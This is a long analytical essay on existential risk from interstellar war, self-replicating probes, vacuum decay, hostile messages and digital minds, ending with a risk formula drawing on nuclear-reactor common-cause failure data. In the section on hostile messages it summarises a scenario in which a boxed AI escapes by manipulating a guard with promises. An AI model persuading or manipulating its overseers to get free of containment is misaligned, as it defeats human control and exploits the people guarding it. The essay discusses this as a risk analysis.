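### Lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets

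In June 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented an analysis of intergalactic war by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, since being close gives the attacker the best chance. Each uses the energy of every star in its own galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light. Millidge considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets, and concludes that a well-prepared defender would have a strong advantage against all of them.

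The most powerful laser in the analysis combines beams from huge numbers of stars and delivers 10^35 watts, about as much as 260 million Suns. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so this laser could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. The estimate given in the episode, a few microseconds, doesn't match its own figures. Stars and planets move so predictably that an attacker could hit them even with information 5 million years old.

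A habitat that sometimes changed course would be much harder to hit. If it changed its speed by one kilometre per second, it could be up to 17 light years from its predicted position after 5 million years. Spreading the beam over that area would give about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the strength of sunlight on Earth. Sweeping a narrow beam across the area would work better, because short bursts could heat a habitat faster than it cooled. But the same laser would need about 7 billion years to vaporise a metre of rock at every point across a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. A laser a hundred times as powerful would need about 70 million years, and habitats could meanwhile move into areas it had already swept.

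*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous online critique of Millidge's physics, objects that light beams spread out as they travel. This is true, but the critique seems to exaggerate the size of the mirrors an attacker would need. By its own formula, focusing infrared light on a spot a few hundred kilometres across in Andromeda would take a mirror about 100 million kilometres wide, but the critique's figure is at least a hundred times larger. Even with mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide, a 10^35-watt beam would arrive more than 20 billion times as intense as sunlight and could break up a planet in less than a day. So the spreading of light would not save a planet, and dispersed habitats don't depend on it for protection.

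Projectiles can carry sensors and steer towards a moving target. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram has as much kinetic energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases, nearly twice the yield of Castle Bravo, the largest US nuclear test. Defenders can stop a projectile without destroying it, by blinding its sensors with a laser and pushing it slightly sideways. It will then probably miss everything, because space is almost empty.

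The critique doubts that deflecting a projectile would take little energy, and estimates about 10^20 joules for one of a million tonnes. Launching it would take at least 10^26, so deflection would still need only about a millionth as much energy. Spotting the projectile in time looks harder. The critique allows about 4,000 seconds for the push, the time a projectile at 90% of light speed takes to cover one light hour. But a defender who first saw it from one light hour away would have only about 400 seconds left, because the light would have taken 3,600 seconds to arrive. Defenders would therefore need sensors far from anything they wanted to protect.

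An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives, and its engine exhaust could be visible for thousands of years. If its rockets expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship stopping from 90% of the speed of light would have to begin braking with about 2.5 million times its final mass, almost all of it fuel. According to the critique, a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel, but it would give off visible radiation. In either case, the surviving ships would face an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry, while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

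On these estimates, a conqueror would almost certainly use more resources than it gained. Wiblin infers that the universe could end up stably divided among civilisations, each keeping the galaxies it settled first. He makes an exception for attackers who want to destroy the other civilisation for its own sake, although even they might get what they wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

### How far the defender's advantage extends

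The defenders Millidge describes prepare long before any attack. They extract hydrogen from their stars and spread it among billions of habitats whose orbits change, giving each habitat enough fuel for billions of years. They also keep hidden weapons for striking back. Wiblin stresses that humanity has done none of this and is especially vulnerable while it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

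Digital minds might find it particularly hard to live far apart because communication delays would feel long to them, which is also why Hanson expects them to crowd into cities. A reply from a habitat one light second away would take two seconds, which would feel like 33 minutes to minds running a thousand times faster than humans. They might therefore put off dispersing until a war began, which could be too late because a laser beam would arrive without warning.

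The defender's advantage is also much smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, though the defender might still survive. At a distance of ten light years, a laser's aiming information would be 20 years old when the beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second would be within 630 million kilometres of its predicted position, less than the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. A laser as powerful as the Sun could vaporise a metre of rock at every point in that area in about three years. If the habitat could change its speed by ten kilometres per second, the laser would need about 300 years.

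Millidge also assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. According to the critique, this is circular because real opponents would usually be unequal. That seems too harsh, since studying equal opponents is a reasonable way to find out whether distance itself favours one side. But this assumption means that a small settlement could not rely on the result against an attacker with a thousand times its resources.

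This is only modestly reassuring for digital minds in the next few centuries, because their wars would probably be fought on one planet or within one solar system. Defenders there would have seconds or minutes of warning, or a few months if the attackers had only slow missiles.

### Machines that copy themselves

A single settlement could release self-replicating probes, which could remove much of the protection that distance gives. Known physics does not appear to forbid such probes, and they could spread anywhere that has enough energy and raw material. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would take about a million years to cross our galaxy.

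Defenders could see a fast probe coming, particularly when it braked, but would get no more warning than for a projectile. A probe could also stop first at an uninhabited star and copy itself using local material. If each probe made one copy every ten years, there would be more than a billion after 300 years. They could then build lasers a few light years from their targets, rather than millions of light years away. Wiblin therefore wants defenders to monitor their whole galaxy for probes, with enough spare equipment to continue under bombardment.

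In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone argued that destruction eventually beats any defence, giving the example that countries take thousands of years to build but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. However, the attack-defence balance depends on how hard a country is to protect, rather than how long it took to build. Nuclear missiles are so hard to defend against partly because they arrive in about half an hour and cities can't move. An attack on mobile habitats many light years away would take years to arrive, and the habitats could move in that time.

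One reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that civilisations could defend themselves against probes, and that most other proposed catastrophes rely on shaky assumptions about physics. The claim about probes seems right if the defenders control most of the surrounding space. In a galaxy with only a few settled systems, however, probes could multiply for a long time before anyone noticed them.

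### Vacuum decay and the expanding universe

Vacuum decay would give no warning, because its boundary would arrive at about the same time as any light from it. Nobody has proposed a plausible defence.

Its reach would still be limited. Sandberg called it only a local problem, because the universe is expanding and some regions are moving apart too quickly for anything to cross between them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years for anything that leaves the Earth today, including light. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe lie within it. According to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. But they cannot serve as refuges for anyone from Earth, because a ship leaving now could never reach them either.

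A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might permanently reduce the risk of extinction to zero. This works only because the universe is expanding, since light would otherwise eventually catch any ship. On standard figures, a ship that left today at almost the speed of light would be safe only from things triggered on Earth more than about 12 billion years from now.

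Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be permanently out of reach of all the others. To have an even chance of surviving until then, a civilisation would need to keep its annual risk from vacuum decay below about one in 200 billion. Even after that, the expansion of the universe would not protect settlements in the same group from each other. Gravity holds together the 55 members of our Local Group, including Andromeda, so a war like the one Millidge imagines would still be possible there.

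These limits assume that the expansion will keep accelerating. Ord notes that this is the most widely accepted model but not settled science, and that the limits might not hold if it is wrong.

### Hostile programs and messages

Millidge's three weapons all have to hit or capture something physical, but a hostile message works if a recipient runs the program it contains. The message travels at the speed of light and can spread from one listener to the next, up to the same limit as vacuum decay.

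Physics clearly allows such messages, but it is much less certain that one could kill everyone who received it. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, consider a message sent by aliens. People could safely print a simple picture or a short text, although its meaning might still do harm. A long technical message would probably need a computer to display or decompress it, and the decompression instructions would themselves be a program. Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody could be certain such a message was safe. They also point out that sending one would take fewer resources than sending warships.

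Hippke and Learned's main example is a message containing an artificial intelligence that offers to answer questions. Scientists run it on an isolated computer on the Moon and prepare bombs to destroy it if necessary. The system might still persuade someone to release it, perhaps by promising a guard a cure for his dying daughter. Hippke and Learned argue that if there is any chance of escape in each period, the system will eventually get out. This holds only if the experiment never ends and the chance doesn't fall towards zero, and the scientists could end the experiment at any time by switching the computer off. Hippke and Learned think the overall risk is very small and encourage people to read any message that arrives.

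Digital minds may be more exposed than biological ones to attacks sent as messages. A digital mind is stored as data on a computer, so a program that took over the computer might be able to edit or erase the mind. A message can deceive a biological reader but can't directly rewrite the reader's brain. Digital minds might also travel between stars as radio signals, and a settlement that received them would have to run complicated programs from elsewhere.

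The worst danger may come from settlements that share an origin rather than from aliens, because those settlements might still have the same formats and flaws, as minds running on the same software on Earth would. An alien would have to design a program for unfamiliar machines or persuade someone to build a machine that could run it.

Defenders would have some protections that take few resources. A digital signature, a code that only the real sender can produce, would let them reject messages from strangers, but it wouldn't help if an enemy had already taken over the sender. Defenders could also keep some settlements from receiving any messages. Those settlements would miss warnings and new backups, but no message could harm them, even one that had destroyed many other settlements.

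### Winning a war and killing everyone

An attacker can win without coming close to killing everyone, so most of the population might survive a military defeat. Nautilus describes how the sides in a space war might bomb cargo ships, cut off supplies and jam radio signals until one side gave up because its losses had become unacceptable.

Even if a victor killed all its enemies, extinction would require the victor to die too, whether from retaliation, its own weapons or something else. Ordinary conquest is therefore less dangerous in this respect than probes that turn on their makers, vacuum decay or a hostile program that spreads back to its senders. The hidden weapons Millidge recommends could reduce the chance of war, but for the same reason they could make any war that did occur more likely to kill everyone.

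A defence can also fail at almost every habitat and still leave survivors. Suppose 10^15 minds live in a billion habitats, with a million in each. An enemy attacks every habitat a thousand times, and the defences have an independent 99% chance of stopping each attack. The chance that a particular habitat survives is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. On average, about 43,000 habitats would survive, with 43 billion minds. The defenders would have lost more than 99.99% of their population but would still have several times as many minds as there are humans today.

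The survivors would not be safe if the enemy kept attacking. After 2,500 attacks on each habitat, the chance that any of the billion had survived would be about 1%. To keep attacking, the enemy would have to keep finding the remaining habitats while they moved, hid or built new ones. But the defences might fail together, for instance if all the habitats used the same sensors.

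## What counts as extinction, and what a survivable war would cost

A war that left 43 billion digital minds alive might not leave a single biological human. Suppose that 10 billion humans live on Earth and 10^15 digital minds live throughout the Solar System. The humans would be only 0.001% of the population, so a war could kill all of them and barely change the share killed. Humans would also be easier to kill by accident, because they die within weeks without food, while a digital mind can survive in storage without power. Digital minds might run the farms, water supplies and power grids, and if two digital powers fought over the grids, humans could starve without either side wanting to harm them.

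The two risks could be very different. In the earlier example with twenty independent sites, each with an even chance of surviving, about one war in 10,000 would cause total extinction. If all humans lived at one of those sites, about half of the wars would cause human extinction.

People disagree about whether the death of every human should count as extinction. In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* explains that "our" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future in which conscious AI systems live good lives after killing all humans would not count as extinction. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), where forum members explained their votes, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that extinction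 in this sense is mostly a risk from future war. He thought this risk deserved some attention but wasn't the main priority now.

### Estimates that depend on who counts

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the definition. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion from the same week, a participant posting as finm put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because it is hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no AI systems behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the chance at about 90% unless there is a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligence. He expected AI systems to wipe out the biosphere, and thought they probably wouldn't matter morally. Both could be picturing the same world, in which AI systems still run but no people are left,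 and only Colbourn would call that extinction.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a figure of 1% to 5% for a different event, in which humans and most other mammals die, no species capable of technology evolves again, and all life dies out within about a billion years. This would have to happen before AI systems could look after themselves, since otherwise they would survive. Until digital minds can run their own mines, factories and power stations, human extinction would probably lead to total extinction. After that, a war could cause human extinction without total extinction.

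### Would digital survivors be enough?

On one view, it doesn't matter what the survivors are made of. If digital minds can have lives as good as ours, a war that killed every human would be a massacre but not an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's potential would remain. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves use the word "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not.

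This view depends on what the survivors would be like. A commenter on *Announcing* ranked a future controlled by AI systems with the wrong goals below one in which all life on Earth ended, because if it ended, aliens might settle the same part of space and might share more of our values than those systems would. Another forum member, Charlie Harrison, warned that the future could be very bad if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. The winning side in a war might enslave the survivors, which would make their survival much less reassuring.

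William Kiely objected that the forum's definition of extinction differed from what most people mean by the word, and he ignored it when he voted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise counts only *Homo sapiens*, and distinguishes human extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence.

Human extinction could be a great and permanent loss even if most of the future's potential survived. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and that human extinction would end friendships, family celebrations, singing and much else that people value. Digital minds might continue some of this. Emulations would remember human childhoods and might go on singing human songs, so the loss would probably be smaller if the survivors were emulations than if they were minds trained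 from scratch. But someone who values humanity for its own sake need not accept digital minds of either kind as a replacement, however happy they were.

Whether the survivors are conscious seems more important than what they are made of. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, responded to Kiely by suggesting a different definition. A world with morally valuable digital minds would still count as survival, but a world in which AI systems without consciousness or moral value had replaced humans would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people with different moral views would then disagree about whether extinction had happened. He also asked what to call a world in which only a small part of an AI system had any moral value. These problems are a good reason to keep moral judgements out of a forecasting question. But consciousness is hard to ignore when deciding how much to fear a war,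 because machines that experience nothing could not enjoy the future.

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, thinks that simulated worlds could be a valuable fallback if better futures became impossible, but only if the minds in them could be conscious. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. Suppose, for illustration, that the digital survivors of a war would also have a 60% chance of being conscious. If the annual chance of a war that kills all humans is one in 1,000, and the annual chance of one that also destroys all digital systems is one in a million, then the annual chance of a war that leaves no conscious minds, human or digital, is about one in 2,500.

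That is 400 times the one in a million we would get by assuming all the digital systems were conscious. Adding more digital systems of the same type would not help, because if one of them can't be conscious, neither can a trillion. A few thousand humans in a well-supplied refuge would be a much better safeguard in case the digital systems are not conscious.

### A war that kills a trillion minds

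Suppose digital minds are conscious, and a war kills a trillion out of 10^15 of them without affecting anyone else's long-run survival. The war would kill about ten times as many minds as all the humans ever born. If each death matters morally, it would be by far the worst event in history.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end humanity's future. By the same reasoning, a war that killed 0.1% of digital minds would be much closer to peace than to extinction.

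How much closer depends on how long the future would have lasted. If a population of 10^15 minds could last another million years, and each mind lived for a century, there would be 10^19 lives to come.

| What counts as a loss | Total extinction compared with the war | Chance of extinction that is as bad as the war |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1,000 times as bad | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths and lost future lives | 10 million times as bad | 1 in 10 million |

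Someone who counts lost future lives could therefore accept the certain death of a trillion minds to lower the chance of extinction by two in 10 million. For someone who counts only deaths, this would be a terrible choice, because it would save only 200 million minds on average.

A person who counts only deaths can still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, wrote in the forum debate that he sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake, but that preventing extinction would benefit the billions who would otherwise die. MacAskill pointed out that the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would be worth more than $1 trillion. Tremlett doubted that the figure applies to risks this large, because government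 departments use it for much smaller trade-offs.

MacAskill also doubts that the size of the future should decide everything. He compares a large and very happy civilisation that stays in the Solar System for about five billion years with a gamble that has a 10% chance of producing a civilisation twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to population, the gamble has twice the expected value, but MacAskill finds choosing it problematic. He thinks there are also serious problems with views on which extra people add less and less value. On such a view, extinction could still be much worse than the war, though perhaps not 10 million times as bad.

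Counting only total welfare leads to another strange result, because survivors can replace the dead with copies of themselves. If the population could double every four weeks and the hardware survived, replacing 0.1% of it would take about an hour. The total loss from the war would then be only about 55 million years of life, roughly the same as from the early deaths of a million people. But a copy of somebody else doesn't give a victim's life back, which is a strong reason to count deaths separately. People can do this while also caring about the long-term future.

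### What a backup would save

If the victims had backups, the survivors could try to bring back the victims themselves. On a psychological account of identity, a person survives as long as enough of their memories, character and plans continue, so a restored victim has lost only the time since the last backup. With a backup every 30 days, the average loss is 15 days, which adds up to about 41 billion years of experience for a trillion victims. That total would be a thousand times greater for minds that run as fast as Hanson's typical em.

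Other accounts require the same physical system to continue, or the same process to run without a break. On these accounts, the restored mind is a new person with the victim's memories. Friends might be comforted and employers would regain a skilled worker, but the victim would still be dead. If survivors restored 90% of the trillion victims, the death toll would be 100 billion on the psychological account and a trillion on the others.

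Parfit argued instead that what matters is our psychological connections to a future person, even if that person isn't strictly us. A recent backup would preserve nearly all of these connections, while one from decades earlier might preserve few. This seems the most useful account for comparing wars, because the loss grows with the age of the backup.

Restoration also can't undo what happened before the deletion. If a mind was terrified in its last hour, the terror was real even though the restored version doesn't remember it. A mind that spends a century in storage may also wake to find that all its friends have changed or died. If nobody ever restarts a stored mind, being stored is hardly better for it than being dead.

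Some victims might have no backup, but might have a million nearly identical copies running elsewhere. A participant in the symposium asked MacAskill whether many nearly identical lives are worth as much as the same number of very different ones. If they are not, a war that deleted a million recent copies of one worker might be less bad than one that killed a million very different people. But each copy could still suffer, and the longer it had lived apart from the others, the more would be lost with it.

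### How much of the future is at stake

The case for sacrificing a trillion minds to avoid extinction assumes that avoiding it once secures the next million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are often far too high. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding happy lives makes the world better. The journal *Ethics* published a later version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

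The first mistake is to confuse a cut in one period's risk with a cut in the total risk over all later periods. Bostrom once imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would mean 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this is true only of a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving that long is

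(1 − r)^10,000,000

To raise this to even a millionth of a percent, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (the paper prints 1.6). Many people who study existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so every century would have to be about 100,000 times safer. People alive today might make their own century safer, but they have little control over the millions of centuries that follow.

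The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else causes extinction later. Thorstad illustrates this with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to make biological catastrophes 1% less likely. They assume that 10 billion people could live on Earth for a million years. The table uses their highest figure for biological extinction risk, 2% per century.

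| Assumptions | Life-years gained | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| No background risk, permanent cut (original estimate) | 2 trillion | $0.125 |
| 20% total risk per century, permanent cut | 5 billion | $50 |
| 20% total risk per century, cut lasts one century | 1 billion | $250 |

With both corrections, the programme costs 2,000 times as much per life-year as in the original estimate. Thorstad takes about $100 per life-year as the benchmark for the best global health charities, so the programme goes from being far more cost-effective than those charities to being less cost-effective.

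Background risk has a similar effect on the comparison between extinction and the war. If 10^15 digital minds faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, they could expect only about 4 × 10^15 further lives instead of 10^19. Total extinction would then be about 5,000 times as bad as the war, much closer to the ratio of 1,000 we get by counting only deaths. A high risk of extinction therefore makes preventing any one cause less valuable, because something else will probably destroy the future anyway. People often assume the opposite.

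The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that the risk might not stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation could ever reduce its risk to almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Preventing an extinction would then be worth about 1% as much as if it guaranteed a safe future, but that could still be an enormous amount.

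Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly lowers the cost per life-year in Thorstad's example. Suppose that surviving this century brings a 1% chance of no further risk for the rest of the million years, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20%. The cost of cutting the risk for one century then falls from $250 to about $12 per life-year. A chance of one in 1,300 would bring it down to $100. Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently the "time of perils" hypothesis, and doubts that there is good evidence for it. But he would have to be very confident that the hypothesis is false for the cost to stay above his benchmark here.

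One commenter on the reply thought that safety in numbers, much as Grilo describes it, was a better reason to expect the risk to fall. If so, wars fought before the population becomes huge and widely dispersed threaten the most future lives. If new settlements instead raise the risk, surviving an early war would do much less to secure future lives.

### How many minds would there be?

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is neglecting population dynamics by assuming that a population will grow to whatever size its resources can support. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could feed. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more humans will ever be born if current trends continue. If 30 billion future people each lived for a century, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme cut extinction risk for one century,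 it would cost about $420 per life-year, even with no later risk of extinction.

Digital minds could change this completely. Thorstad leaves them out of his calculations because their possibility, likelihood and value are uncertain, and because their populations might behave very differently from ours. He notes that digital minds designed to value expansion may be much more likely than humans to reach a large part of their maximum population. Someone who values large future populations might then want to protect digital minds even at the expense of humans. Thorstad leaves readers to judge this implication. Acting on it would be disastrous if the digital minds turned out not to be conscious.

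In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a 1% chance of filling space with as many minds as possible makes the expected number a hundredth of the maximum. The arithmetic is right, but a commenter pointed out that in ordinary life, expected payoffs often shrink as the promised rewards grow. The probability of 10^52 future lives could be so small that the expected number of lives is also very small.

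The harm done by a survivable war also depends on how quickly the population recovers. Thorstad cites economists who think that wars and famines in the coming decades might reduce the number of future human lives by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would. A human population with low birth rates might never replace the people it lost, so a war that killed 10% of people could also prevent 2 or 3 billion future births. Digital minds that doubled every four weeks could replace the same share in about four days if their hardware survived. The war would then hardly change the number of future lives, but in a population of 10^15 it would still have killed 100 trillion minds.

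## One calculation for all three positions

A population can recover from a war that kills 100 trillion minds only if somebody, or some stored copy, comes through it. The three positions disagree about how likely that is, but their formulas fit together into one approximate annual extinction risk:

w[c + (1 − c)q^K] + [1 − (1 − e)^M]

Here w is the chance of a very large war in a given year. The bracket after it is the chance that such a war kills everyone, either through a common-cause loss (c) or by destroying all K independent sites separately, each with probability q. The last bracket is the chance that at least one of M actors kills everyone that year, if each does so with probability e. A catastrophe counted in e has to be left out of c, or it would be counted twice.

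The formula is only for comparing the three positions, and its inputs are illustrations, not estimates. It also simplifies slightly by adding the two parts. The exact method is to multiply the chances of surviving each danger, as *Universal Doomsday* (2013) does in calculating how long civilisations last. The difference is tiny when the risks are small. For example, two dangers of 0.1% a year add up to 0.2%, and the exact answer is 0.1999%.

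### Four cases

All four cases use w = 0.01, which means one very large war per century on average, and q = 0.5.

| Case | K | c | M | Annual risk | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sites | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| Three sites | 3 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.13% | 71% | almost 100% |
| Shared weakness | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
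| Many actors | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 billion, with e = 10^−12 | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |

With a thousand independent sites, no common cause and no actor able to destroy everything, the annual risk is about 10^−303. Grilo's remark about trillions of dead digital minds holds best in this world. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo's later analysis of deaths in conflicts, again found an astronomically low risk for humans, because the curve starts to fall abruptly once a year's deaths pass about 0.1% of the world's population. That result comes from the sizes of past conflicts, whereas the near-zero risk in the table comes entirely from assuming that the sites are independent. With w and q as above and no dangerous actors, the formula gives a risk as low as Grilo's earlier 6.36 × 10^−14 a year only if a civilisation has at least 38 independent sites and c is below about six in a trillion.

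The three-site case and the shared-weakness case have the same c, but the three-site case is about 1,250 times as dangerous. Nearly all the risk to three sites comes from losing them one by one, rather than together as with a thousand sites.

In the case with many actors, war contributes only a thousandth of the risk. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same expression for actors who could each end a civilisation, and showed that the median survival time is about 0.7/(M × e) years. In one of his examples, each of a million people has a one in a billion chance per year of ending their civilisation. M × e is then 0.001, as in the table, so the median survival time is about 700 years.

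A billion actors may be far too many. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* refers to "potentially hundreds of thousands" of independent actors. At the same e, 300,000 actors would add a risk of only 0.00003% a year, less than a third of the risk from war in the shared-weakness case. Over ten million years, however, the risk from these actors alone would reach about 95%. JordanStone's claim that catastrophe is almost inevitable can therefore be true over such a period even if the danger is negligible in any one century.

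### Where the number of minds comes in

The formula does not include the number of minds, so a higher estimate than Shiller's of how many digital minds there may be in the coming decades would not by itself change the result. A larger population can affect the risk only by changing w, c, q, K or M. It would need more energy, which might spread it over more sites and raise K. It might also contain more groups that could fight each other, which would raise w, and more people able to build a weapon that reaches everyone, which would raise M. If the extra minds were all copies running on the same software, c might rise too. The effect on q could go either way, since a richer population could build both better defences and better weapons.

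These changes can have opposing effects, as in Ord's model of settled planets. Suppose a civilisation starts with three sites and a million dangerous actors, and both numbers grow in proportion to its population. The other inputs are the same as in the case with many actors.

| Population compared with the start | K | M | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 million | 0.125% |
| 10 times | 30 | 10 million | 0.0011% |
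| 100 times | 300 | 100 million | 0.010% |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 | 1 billion | 0.100% |

This civilisation becomes more than a hundred times safer when it grows tenfold, but loses nearly all of that gain when it grows another hundredfold. If M stayed at one million instead, because one government prevented everyone else from getting the weapon, the risk at the largest size would be only 0.0002% a year.

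### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the others alone. A dash means that the case has no actors to remove.

| Change | Three sites | Shared weakness | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125% | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| w falls from 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.013% | 0.00001% | 0.100% |
| K doubles | 0.016% | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.73% | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
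| c falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 0.125% | 0.00001% | 0.100% |
| M falls from 1 billion to 100 million | – | – | 0.010% |

Which input matters most depends on the case. As in the formula for a single war, adding sites helps when there are few of them, and lowering c helps when there are many. Making very large wars rarer helps in both cases, but with a billion dangerous actors, only M and e make a noticeable difference.

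Because w is a probability, its effect has an upper limit. Even if very fast minds fought a very large war every year, the risk in the shared-weakness case would rise only from 0.0001% to 0.01% a year. M could grow much more, and suddenly. Sotos estimates that about two people can end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He also counted about 180,000 people who each published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Most of them could not make a civilisation-ending organism, but if a discovery made it easy for them, M would rise about 90,000-fold without any change in population.

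Sotos adds that designed software would probably be less diverse than living things, so a weapon against machine minds might be comparatively easy to build. He would also treat each settled planet as a separate civilisation, since one attack need not reach them all. Someone who can destroy only one planet therefore isn't counted in M. Such a person could still destroy individual sites, but the formula counts those losses only when they happen in a very large war.

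The value of q hardly affects the risk to a thousand sites until it gets very close to 1. In the shared-weakness case, the annual risk is only 0.00014% when q is 0.99, but 0.37% when q is 0.999, because a war that destroys 999 sites in every thousand has a good chance of destroying the last one too. The safety of a thousand sites therefore depends on no enemy being able to find and destroy nearly all of them.

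### Evidence about shared failures

Nobody has measured c for a civilisation, but engineers at nuclear power stations face a small version of the same problem. A reactor might have three backup generators when one is enough, and a single maintenance mistake could disable all three. The simplest method in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) splits a part's chance of failing into shares for separate failures and for failures of the whole group. The bracket c + (1 − c)q^K makes the same split.

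The commission's own models also allow some of the parts to fail together. If each of three parts fails with probability Q, the chance that all three fail is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of failures that disable exactly one, two or three parts. The middle term covers two parts failing together and the third failing separately. The formula for war leaves out this possibility.

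Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors and Causal Alpha Factors*, estimated these shares from American reactor records for 1997 to 2015. They found 268 common-cause events, 56 of which disabled every part in the group. For groups of three, α₁ is 98.1%, α₂ is 1.4% and α₃ is 0.47%. If Q is 1%, three independent parts would all fail together one time in a million. With the measured shares, they do so about 50 times in a million, and 47 of those come from common-cause events that disable all three parts, though such events make up less than half a percent of failures.

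Complete failure is rarer in larger groups. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 2% of failures in groups of two disable both parts, and about 0.02% of failures in groups of eight disable all eight, roughly an 85-fold fall. If the parts were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, the fall would be a trillionfold. The figure for groups of eight is uncertain, because only two of the 56 complete failures were in groups of that size and the estimate relies partly on a fitted curve. Still, it suggests that c might fall somewhat as K rises, instead of staying at 0.0001 as in the table of cases.

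Separation also seems to help. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only 10% involved similar parts in different reactor units. Until it has better data, the NRC tells its analysts to multiply their estimates for such shared failures by 0.1. If settlements gained as much from separation, c would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001, which is still far from zero. But these records cover accidents at well-inspected power stations. An enemy would look for flaws that the sites had in common, so c in a war could be much higher than an estimate based on accidents.

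### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same K every year, which assumes that survivors rebuild every lost site before the next war. If nobody rebuilt anything, and each very large war destroyed half of the remaining sites on average, a thousand sites would last about ten or eleven wars. The chance of losing them all within 1,000 years would then be about 40%, compared with 0.1% in the shared-weakness case.

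To avoid this decline, the number of sites would have to grow by about 0.7% a year between wars, enough to double in a century. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives a similar condition for settling the galaxy: life can keep spreading as long as colonies send out successful ships more often than they die out. Growth of 0.7% a year looks easy if each war leaves enough industry to build new sites.

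Disasters can also follow one another. A war might leave half of the sites standing but destroy the only factories that make their spare parts, and a second disaster might destroy the remaining sites ten years later. If each very large war had even a 1% chance of starting such a chain, these chains would add 0.01% a year to the risk of extinction, a hundred times the whole risk in the shared-weakness case. One could raise c to include them, but c would then cover much more than the war itself.

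The inputs may also change over time. If M grew by 1% a year, Sotos's method would give a median survival time of about 210 years in the case with many actors, instead of about 690. He warns that such growth becomes absurd over long periods, because there would eventually be more actors than the universe could hold. Better defences could also make e fall as M rose.

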